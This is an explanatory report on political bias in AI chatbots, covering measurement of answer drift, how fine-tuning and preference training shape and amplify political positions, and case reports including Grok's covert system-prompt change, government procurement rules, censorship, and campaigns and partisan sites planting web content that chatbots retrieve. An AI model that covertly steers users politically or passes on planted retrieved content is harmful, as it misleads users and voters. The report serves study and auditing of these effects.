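Suppose a chatbot rates a tax cut at +2 today and +3 next month. The change could be drift, or the chatbot might have answered +3 if asked a second time today. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how much the same system's answers vary when a question is repeated.

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 through their ordinary chat interfaces from September 13 to October 12, 2026. Opus 5 was tested at two effort settings. Each chatbot rated the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions, from the Obama administration to the second Trump administration, on a scale from −5 to +5. It also rated 15 hypothetical reforms. Vasilyev ran every prompt twice a day, the second time immediately after the first and in a fresh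 chat.

| Comparison of ratings of the same presidential action | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, two runs on the same day | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

(The first two rows leave out Mistral, whose system changed during the month. The third leaves out the comparison between the two Opus settings, which differed by only 0.38.)

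The chatbots' answers gradually drifted by at most about a tenth of a point on an eleven-point scale over the month. Comparing only the first and last weeks would overstate this drift, because it would show a change of about half a point. Answers given within minutes of each other already differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points. The difference grew by 0.08 to 0.20 points from one day to the next, most likely because Vasilyev put the actions in a new random order each day. Over the following 24 days, it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points.

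The larger changes came from the services themselves. On September 27 Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product, a change visible in the interface mainly as a renamed option. The ratings became milder, and the chatbot's stated confidence in its ratings of the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, Vasilyev split the 30 days into two random groups a million times, and almost none of the splits produced one as large.

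Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five of the seven days before its successor came out. It normally gave at most 2.5% of the actions a rating of zero, but on those days the share rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, and words such as "uncertain" or "contested" appeared in its comments about twice as often. Vasilyev picked out those five days after seeing the data, which makes any pattern look stronger than it is. A fairer test compared all the days before the successor's release with all the days from then on, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Claude Sonnet 5 also changed on six days, when it gave a different date for the end of its training data and wrote comments about 16% longer. Anthropic's interface did not show users either change.

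Stable answers can still be slanted. Throughout the month, all five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average ratings and both Trump administrations negative ones. This agreement can't show whether the ratings are right, since the models may share the same errors, and Claude Opus 5 helped choose the list of actions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a "null test" for all such work, in which the auditor takes two samples from one unchanged model and checks that the method finds no difference between them. A study that finds no drift should also state how large a change it could have missed, which depends heavily on the model. In the role-play audit by Khetan and Khetan, Grok's political score had a standard deviation of 30.8 points across 20 scenarios, compared with 13.0 for Claude. If an auditor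 repeated the test with 20 new scenarios, Grok's average would have to move by about 19 points, and Claude's by about 8, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reusing the same scenarios makes smaller changes detectable, because hard and easy scenarios then affect both audits equally.

### How fine-tuning sets a model's positions

The changes that outsiders observe between versions of a model often begin in the company's post-training. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred kind more likely.

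Several methods do this. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), engineers first train a separate "reward model" to score answers the way the raters would. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from the previous stage, and increases the quantity

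log(new probability of preferred answer / old probability) − log(new probability of rejected answer / old probability).

A third method, SimPO, drops the frozen copy, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how these stages change a model's positions. They saved copies of four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. On a sample of 100 answers, its labels matched the researchers' judgment 92% of the time. The drift is the average probability of a stance after a training stage minus the average probability before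 it. If a model's average probability of being neutral on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift would be 0.38.

Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, did shift it toward neutrality by that amount. Nearly all of the shift happened in the first 9% of the training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly became more neutral (0.01) and instead became more supportive of immigration (0.15). The datasets differed in the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People built these datasets to make models useful, and nobody chose them for the views on immigration they contain.

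Preference optimization with two popular datasets changed the model's values much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same position and differed in tone, length or style. If both answers favour admitting more refugees, training the model to choose the better-written one is unlikely to change its position.

They call the resulting drift minimal, but some of their own results show larger changes. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, PPO by 0.20, and DPO by only 0.01. SimPO's increase is about 70% of the WildChat effect. It would be fairer to say that fine-tuning set the starting position and ordinary preference data moved it by amounts that varied with the topic and method.

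To find out whether the data or the methods limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues made a new preference dataset from 9,453 prompts, with a larger model writing one answer for a position and one against it for each prompt. When the preferred answers favoured immigration, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because it keeps the model close to its version from the previous stage. PPO had little effect in either direction, most likely because of its penalty for moving away from that version, and loosening the penalty allowed more drift. Preference training can therefore change a model's politics if the two answers in each pair disagree.

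### How a lopsided dataset becomes a more lopsided model

Real training data contain opinions in unknown proportions, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the proportions themselves in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with and without a college education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they made 11 training sets, in which the share of example answers matching the first group's majority rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Because few questions were suitable, they added 25 rewordings of each question they trained on.

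Two numbers describe the result. The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, leaving out answers that match neither:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score shows whether the model leans further than its training data. If *p* is the share of the data that matches group 1, then

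amplification = agreement − *p*, when *p* is above 0.5
amplification = *p* − agreement, when *p* is below 0.5.

In a hypothetical case, 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. After training, 170 of the model's answers match the Democratic majority and 30 match the Republican one. Agreement is 170 / (170 + 30) = 0.85, and amplification is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. If the data had been 30% Democratic and the counts were reversed, agreement would be 0.15 and amplification would still be 0.15.

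Liu and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) along five paths. All five began with fine-tuning, and some continued with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to each question, a rule scores them, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. In paths with more than one stage, only the last stage's training set contained the imbalance. The table gives averages over the three models and three pairs of groups.

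| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

These are large effects. A model can't agree with a group more than 100% of the time, so the highest possible average across the mixtures is 0.25.

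The final method matters because DPO and GRPO use different training signals. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, regardless of what the model would answer on its own. GRPO uses differences among the model's own answers, so it provides no signal when they all pick the same option. DPO leaves a model very confident in its answers, so they vary little during a GRPO stage that follows. Liu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why DPO followed by GRPO amplifies least.

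Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the models. A model that matches its training data by putting a 70% probability on the Democratic answer to every question scores as 100% Democratic if they record only its most probable answer. When they repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification shrank on every path, most of all after fine-tuning alone, but did not disappear. It also remained when they mixed ordinary task data into the training set.

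The effect has two limits. On questions that the training set didn't cover, the models still moved toward the majority side, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data, which is why the last column is negative. And when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores roughly matched the proportions in the data. Kaplan's experiments suggest some caution about the second limit. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off, but showed no effect when it was on, even with three-quarters of the advice harmful. Kaplan studied harmful behaviour, not politics, but an auditor who tests a model only with reasoning on could miss a political lean in the same way.

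### Removing a preference, and passing it on

A company that discovers a political lean in its model may try to train it away. Liu and colleagues gave another round of training to 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that almost always did. Fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data barely moved them, and a strongly Republican version needed a clear majority of Democratic examples to become neutral. When the training sequence included GRPO, some versions didn't reach neutrality with any mix of examples. DPO followed by GRPO amplified preferences the least, but it also preserved the most of an existing preference.

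Two models can have the same score but differ in how easily that score changes. The researchers told each model to ignore the question and give the other side's answer. Among models with one stage of training after the initial fine-tuning, this reversed 58% of the answers in which neutral models took the side they slightly favoured, compared with 2% for models that had leaned Republican throughout. The instruction had just as little effect on models that had started out Republican and ended up Democratic. But when the researchers undid half of the changes that the last stage of training had made to these models, 59% of those answers flipped back. The figure was 1% for models that had leaned Democratic from the start, a difference that an audit of the finished model would not reveal.

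Preferences can pass from one model to another through data that have nothing to do with politics. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues made pairs of teachers with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections: common-sense puzzles, general knowledge, and school mathematics. They trained students on those answers and then gave the students the opinion questions. To measure the transfer, they subtracted one student's agreement score from the other's:

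preference gap = agreement of student 1 − agreement of student 2.

If the two scores were 0.56 and 0.48, for example, the gap would be 0.08. The average gap was positive for every teacher's training path, collection, pair of groups and student model, including students from a different model family. It is unclear how a mathematics answer carries a trace of its author's politics, but a developer can't assume that such answers are neutral because the questions are. The route is more obvious in WildChat, where a model that learns from GPT-3.5's side of real conversations also learns how GPT-3.5 handled the topic of immigration.

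### Where the lean comes from

The experiments with invented mixtures explain how post-training can enlarge an imbalance, but not why so many commercial models ended up on the left. One possible reason is the amount of left-leaning text in the training data. Ceron and colleagues found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the training collection. They studied three model families whose training collections do not overlap, so one unusual shared dataset can't account for the pattern.

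Santurkar's 2023 survey comparison seems to contradict this. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that models lean somewhat right after pre-training and move left during later training. Part of the disagreement may arise because models that have not yet learned to answer questions are hard to test. When Liu and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three such models, each chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Answers at that stage can reflect the order of the options more than the model's politics. Pre-training and post-training may also both shape a model's politics, since fine-tuning can bring out positions that are common in the pre-training text.

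State media could have a similar effect in some languages. Metaxa and Engler cite research that finds models give more pro-government answers to prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom. If a government controls most of the news in a language, a model trained on text in that language will learn more of the government's account. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because companies may also filter answers to satisfy the same governments.

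DeepSeek's refusals seem more likely to come from a filter. Dai and colleagues found that it refused about 31% of Wikipedia pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Its refusal rates were nearly the same in English (31.4%) and Chinese (30.5%), which suggests that Chinese-language text was not the main cause. Many refusals were error codes with the words "Content Exists Risk", whereas a model's own refusal would normally be a written reply. Chinese law requires AI companies to ensure that generated content reflects "core socialist values".

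A model's values may also come from the people who build it. Metaxa and Engler report that models' ideology tends to resemble that of their developers, by region and by language, and argue that companies' choices reflect both their leaders' goals and the political climate. But a company's location also affects which laws it must obey, whom it hires to rate answers and which language it tests most, so the resemblance doesn't show that employees' opinions get into the product. Developers also don't always get the politics they intend. Gab set out to build a conservative model, but half of its answers in the Washington Post's test still contained only left-leaning arguments. An owner who wants a different result has to counteract any leanings that come from the training text and the borrowed data.

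The most contentious explanation is that training a model to be truthful shifts it to the political left. Fulay and colleagues tested this with reward models, the scoring systems used in PPO. They trained models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to attract false answers, and 4,000 simple machine-written statements. They removed explicitly political material, which made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic.

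The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher. Among the models trained on facts, the lean to the left was strongest on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

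One possible explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often true. The results on unions suggest this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because whether unions should have more power is mostly a question of values. A second is that the models had already learned to associate scientific and encyclopaedic writing with left-leaning positions, perhaps because the two appear together in pre-training text. Training that rewards text for sounding factual would then also reward left-leaning positions. A third is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues looked for simple differences in wording that might link falsehood to right-leaning language. They found signs of such a link in the machine-written facts but not in the other three collections, and they did not settle on a cause.

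Their models were small by current standards, and a reward model is only one part of a chatbot's training. Aksoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's models became less left-leaning between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. If accuracy itself required a left lean, the newer, more accurate models should have leaned further left. OpenAI was also trying to make its models more objective over those years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. It does suggest that a company can make a model both more accurate and less left-leaning.

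## Case reports: owners, governments and campaigns that changed what chatbots say

There are faster ways to change a chatbot's politics than training it. An owner can edit the system prompt overnight, a government can pass a law or set conditions on the chatbots it buys, and a political campaign with no access to the model can publish web pages for the chatbot to find. Users, journalists and researchers have documented examples of each since 2024.

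### Grok in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok for shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its reply. It did the same in replies to other users for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok's replies on X are public, so people could see that others were getting the same unrelated claims.

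xAI explained that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without authorization, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change got past the company's review process, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reports.

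Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had earlier accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The chatbot's new subject matched its owner's views, which is grounds for suspicion, but an employee could have made the change unasked. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. That reply alone would be poor evidence, because chatbots can produce plausible but false accounts of their own behaviour, but the company's statement confirmed that there had been an instruction.

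xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". They could read a recent directive telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on July 8. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material of the kind found in its training data. xAI later blamed an update to code outside the model, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

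The two incidents suggest that a chatbot is easy to steer but harder to steer precisely. The May instruction concerned one topic, but Grok raised it with people who had asked about baseball. The July instructions concerned tone, and Grok praised Hitler, though there is no sign that anyone at xAI wanted that. Nobody measured whether either episode changed what users believed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment prompted by the May episode, tested covert steering and found very small effects.

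### Google's limits on Gemini

Google changed Gemini's political behaviour openly. Metaxa and Engler recount that the company restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has more recently had it present both sides of political questions. In the Washington Post's audit, Gemini almost always gave both sides, which is consistent with the second policy.

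A chatbot's refusal to discuss an election favours no candidate directly, but it sends voters to other sources, which may be better or worse than the chatbot. A both-sides answer keeps voters using the chatbot and lets Google decide which two sides to present. Google's usage records could show what people did after a refusal, but no published study has used them to compare the two policies.

In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. An American executive order issued the following year cited such an incident, without naming the model, as evidence that developers were building ideology into AI.

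### The US order on "woke AI"

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
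- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order applies only to government purchases and says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

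The ban on developers' judgments is narrower than the order's title suggests, because it covers only intentional choices that users can't readily see. It arguably doesn't cover a political lean a model picked up from its training text, and it might permit a conservative or liberal system prompt that every user could read. A hidden instruction to raise a political topic, like the one Grok received two months earlier, is almost exactly what the ban forbids.

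The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, turned the order into purchasing rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer built or tested the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, content filters, results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, and told them to amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable". The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

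In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause that asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required them to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

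GSA then softened the clause. The version that took effect on October 19 mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask for facts. But the government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking will follow.

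The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. In an October 20 memo, it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied model contract language, which each branch may adapt to the risks of a purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). As of December 2026, the order stands, but what a company must promise depends on which part of the government is buying.

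The case for the order is that a government should be able to insist on accurate tools without dictating what private customers buy. The text reassured some observers who had feared something stricter. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute thought compliance would be straightforward, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI called the text "pretty reasonable" but disliked its title, according to Jewish World Review.

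Critics object to both the order's aim and its enforcement. Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's, which stressed accountability for unlawful discrimination by AI, and describes Trump's view as the inverse. Metaxa and Engler warn that efforts to make models look unbiased could make them less accurate, which would put the order's two principles in conflict. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the goal of neutral AI but objects that vendors evaluate themselves, that complaints go to the vendor, and that companies with existing contracts may escape review.

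Hickok's best example is Grok. A coalition that included Hickok's organization told OMB that buying Grok violated the order, citing the chatbot's "white genocide" claims and its doubts about the Holocaust death toll. The administration instead expanded Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. xAI had reversed the May change before Trump signed the order, so the company can argue that the government is buying a corrected product. Independent tests could show whether the product is corrected, but OMB's guidance does not require them.

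It is also unclear whether the order has changed any chatbot's answers. OpenAI published its test for political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic published its own in November, after the order but before OMB's guidance. The guidance cites paired political prompts, the method Anthropic uses, as an example of a suitable test. The timing is consistent with government pressure, but both companies also had reason to reassure customers of every political persuasion.

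### Censorship by law and by language

In China the law applies to what companies offer the public, and the best evidence of its effect is how often Chinese models refuse politically sensitive topics. Metaxa and Engler report an average refusal rate of around 33%, close to the rate that Dai and colleagues found for DeepSeek. Companies decide how to comply, so outsiders can't tell whether an official asked for a given refusal or an engineer added it to be safe. No user study accompanies these figures, though a person who gets an error message at least knows that something is missing.

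Readers get no such warning from a slanted answer. As Metaxa and Engler note, models tend to give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with little press freedom, and someone who reads only one of those languages would have nothing to compare the answers with. If the cause is training text dominated by state media, a government that controls its newspapers could influence chatbots built abroad without contacting an AI company. This would be a side effect of censorship at home, though a government that noticed it could start publishing text to influence chatbots. It is not known how many people in those countries ask the models political questions or believe the answers.

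### How a web page gets into an answer

Campaigns can't edit a chatbot's system prompt, but they can publish web pages that the chatbot may use in its answers. When someone asks about a candidate, the chatbot's software typically turns the question into search queries, and a search service returns a ranked list of pages. The software adds text from some of those pages to the model's input, along with the question. The model then uses this text to write an answer and links to some of the pages.

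None of this changes the model, so new material can affect answers almost at once. The research company Caucus AI found that newly published Wikipedia content took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

Outsiders can influence what chatbots say at every step. A site's owner can admit or block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were set up to be easier for AI tools to see than centre-left or highly factual ones. If careful publishers block those programs, the model's answers have to be based on the remaining sources. To be found and quoted, a page also needs to rank well and state things plainly. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter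 Has a New Research Assistant* advises candidates to use simple page layouts, add dates and bylines, and answer policy questions in clear, quotable language. It also describes AI answers in one state that cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source on a candidate's economic policy.

### Candidates who rewrite their pages

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature, used CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund that reports how chatbots describe a candidate. He found that chatbots had little information about him. According to The New York Times, when asked whom voters should support in the primary, a chatbot first recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself, the chatbot favoured him.

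One answer before the change and one after is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. The explanation is still plausible, because the new page supplied facts that a search could not have found earlier. The case also shows that it is possible to shape a chatbot's answer without misleading anyone. Voters who asked about Lloyd after the change could learn more about his actual priorities, although a chatbot's recommendation of a candidate based on what each had posted is a poor guide to voting in a primary.

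People who work on or study political uses of AI disagree about how much control candidates have over what chatbots say. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's technology chief, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount", but Haines leads the team that built CampSight. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told the Times that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. Three chatbots repeated "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Alaska Senate candidate Mary Peltola, and Caucus AI could not explain why they repeated that one. The president of the liberal group American Bridge told NOTUS that nobody had yet developed a standard strategy.

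Some consultants propose publishing well beyond a candidate's own website. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a pitch by the firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages, material on YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep revising the content until those answers reflected Minogue's platform. The Minogue campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the pitch does not establish whether the campaign adopted the plan or whether such a plan works.

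### Partisan sites that look like local news

Less than two weeks before the November 2026 midterms, NPR's Huo Jingnan asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which presents itself as a local news outlet. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that all 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. The Beacon was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race, within a network of 37 sites.

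ChatGPT cited the ten sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, while Google's products did not promote them. This suggests that companies can screen out such sources, or at least that some search systems admit them more easily than others. Nobody has established who runs the network. The House campaign committee of McCann's party and one of the candidates the network promoted both denied involvement.

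The practice extends beyond one network. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of seven chatbots in Politico in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 election answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has an interest in this result because it sells labels that would address the problem. Its Politico article says voters unknowingly receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). A citation alone doesn't prove this, since a chatbot can take a polling date from a partisan site without taking its opinions. The missing label still matters, because a reader who sees a link to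 the Beacon has little reason to suspect that it is an advertisement.

Foreign propaganda can get into chatbots' answers in the same way. On October 20, 2026, an account on X posted a fake video accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that when NewsGuard tested Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot the next morning, all three repeated the accusation. A new false claim can spread before reliable sources have had time to publish a rebuttal, a gap that researchers call a data void. The group may not have been targeting chatbots. More than 850,000 people viewed the video on X within a day, and there is no count of how many heard the claim from a chatbot.

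### From changed answers to changed opinions

These cases show that people inside and outside a company can change its chatbot's political answers. The people responsible are harder to identify. xAI confirmed that someone had instructed Grok but named nobody, and the owners of the *Kalamazoo Beacon* remain unknown. The cases are also weak evidence of how common steering is, because those that are discovered tend to be clumsy or public. A prompt that made a chatbot slightly more favorable to one party in private conversations might never be reported.

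None of these cases shows that people's opinions changed. In May 2026, members of Congress warned in the *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026) that a small bias could shape voters' perceptions "in ways no campaign, broadcaster, or newspaper ever could". That is a prediction about voters, but the journalists, companies and campaigns in these cases checked only what the chatbots wrote. Even a win for Lloyd would not have shown that the new page helped, since he was also campaigning in other ways.

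A group that advises many candidates could learn more by choosing at random which of them get help with their web pages first, checking whether chatbots' answers about those candidates change, and then polling voters in both sets of districts. The poll would have to be large, because only voters who asked a chatbot about the race could have seen the difference.

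## Usage records and surveys: how often politics comes up and what users are told

Estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8%, in a Pew Research Center survey, to 40%, in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, reports both figures and attributes the gap to how pollsters ask. The topic seems much rarer in records of conversations. In late September 2026, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

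### How wording changes the survey figures

Other polls from early 2026 show how much wording matters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults surveyed in March, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* covers 1,892 voters surveyed in May. Metaxa and Engler cite two more American polls and a British one.

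| What the poll measured | Who answered | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chatbots for getting news | US adults | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Plans to seek political information from chatbots | US voters | 15% | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* |
| Being very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | US voters | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
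| Having used AI to understand politics at least rarely | Americans | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
| Giving at least one reason for using chatbots to learn about politics | US adults | 44% | Verasight |
| Use of chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election | Eligible UK voters | 13% | Metaxa and Engler |

"At least rarely" includes someone who once asked what a tariff was, while "getting news" suggests a habit. A question about "AI" may also count people who have never opened a chatbot but read the AI summaries above their search results. Six in ten adults in Pew's survey said they read those summaries, and another 10% weren't sure. Pew's 8% comes from a survey taken nine months before the election, so it leaves out anyone who first asked a chatbot about a candidate in the autumn.

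Verasight's 44% is probably too high. Its question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and then asked for the reason, so people who never do this had to pick an answer that contradicted the question. Pew found that only about half of adults use chatbots for any purpose. If both polls were right, nearly nine in ten chatbot users would be using them for politics. The figures for people aged 65 and over can't both be right, because about 35% of Verasight's respondents reported a political use, but only about a quarter of Pew's use chatbots at all. The polls were a few weeks apart, so growth can't explain the difference. Either the wording drew some false answers or Verasight's panel has a larger share of chatbot users than the country does.

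Pew's 8% and the 40% are therefore better read as answers to different questions than as estimates of the same number. The British figure has the most clearly defined period: one eligible voter in eight used a chatbot for election information within a single week, two years before the American midterms.

People are warier of taking a chatbot's advice than of using one to look things up. In Verasight's poll, 63% said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Republicans (59%) and Democrats (63%) hardly differed on this, but age groups did. About 48% of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with the idea, compared with 22% of those 65 and over.

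### What people ask Claude

A chatbot company can count conversations instead of relying on people's memories. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Among American conversations on its consumer app:

- 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues
- 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting
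- about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for
- about 0.002% included a request that broke Anthropic's election rules

The last two figures rest on very few cases. In a sample of this size, 0.01% is 25 conversations and 0.002% is five.

The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems of data that Anthropic released for April and May, puts politics at about 0.5% of American conversations. That ranks it 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. In these data, each conversation is classified by its main subject. Anthropic's 5.75% figure includes any conversation that touches on public affairs, such as a student's research on a policy or a question about a government service.

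The two analyses found similarly low rates of advice. Free Systems found that nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3% advice or a recommendation. Since political conversations made up 0.5% of the total, that 3% is 0.015% of all conversations, close to Anthropic's 0.01% for voting advice.

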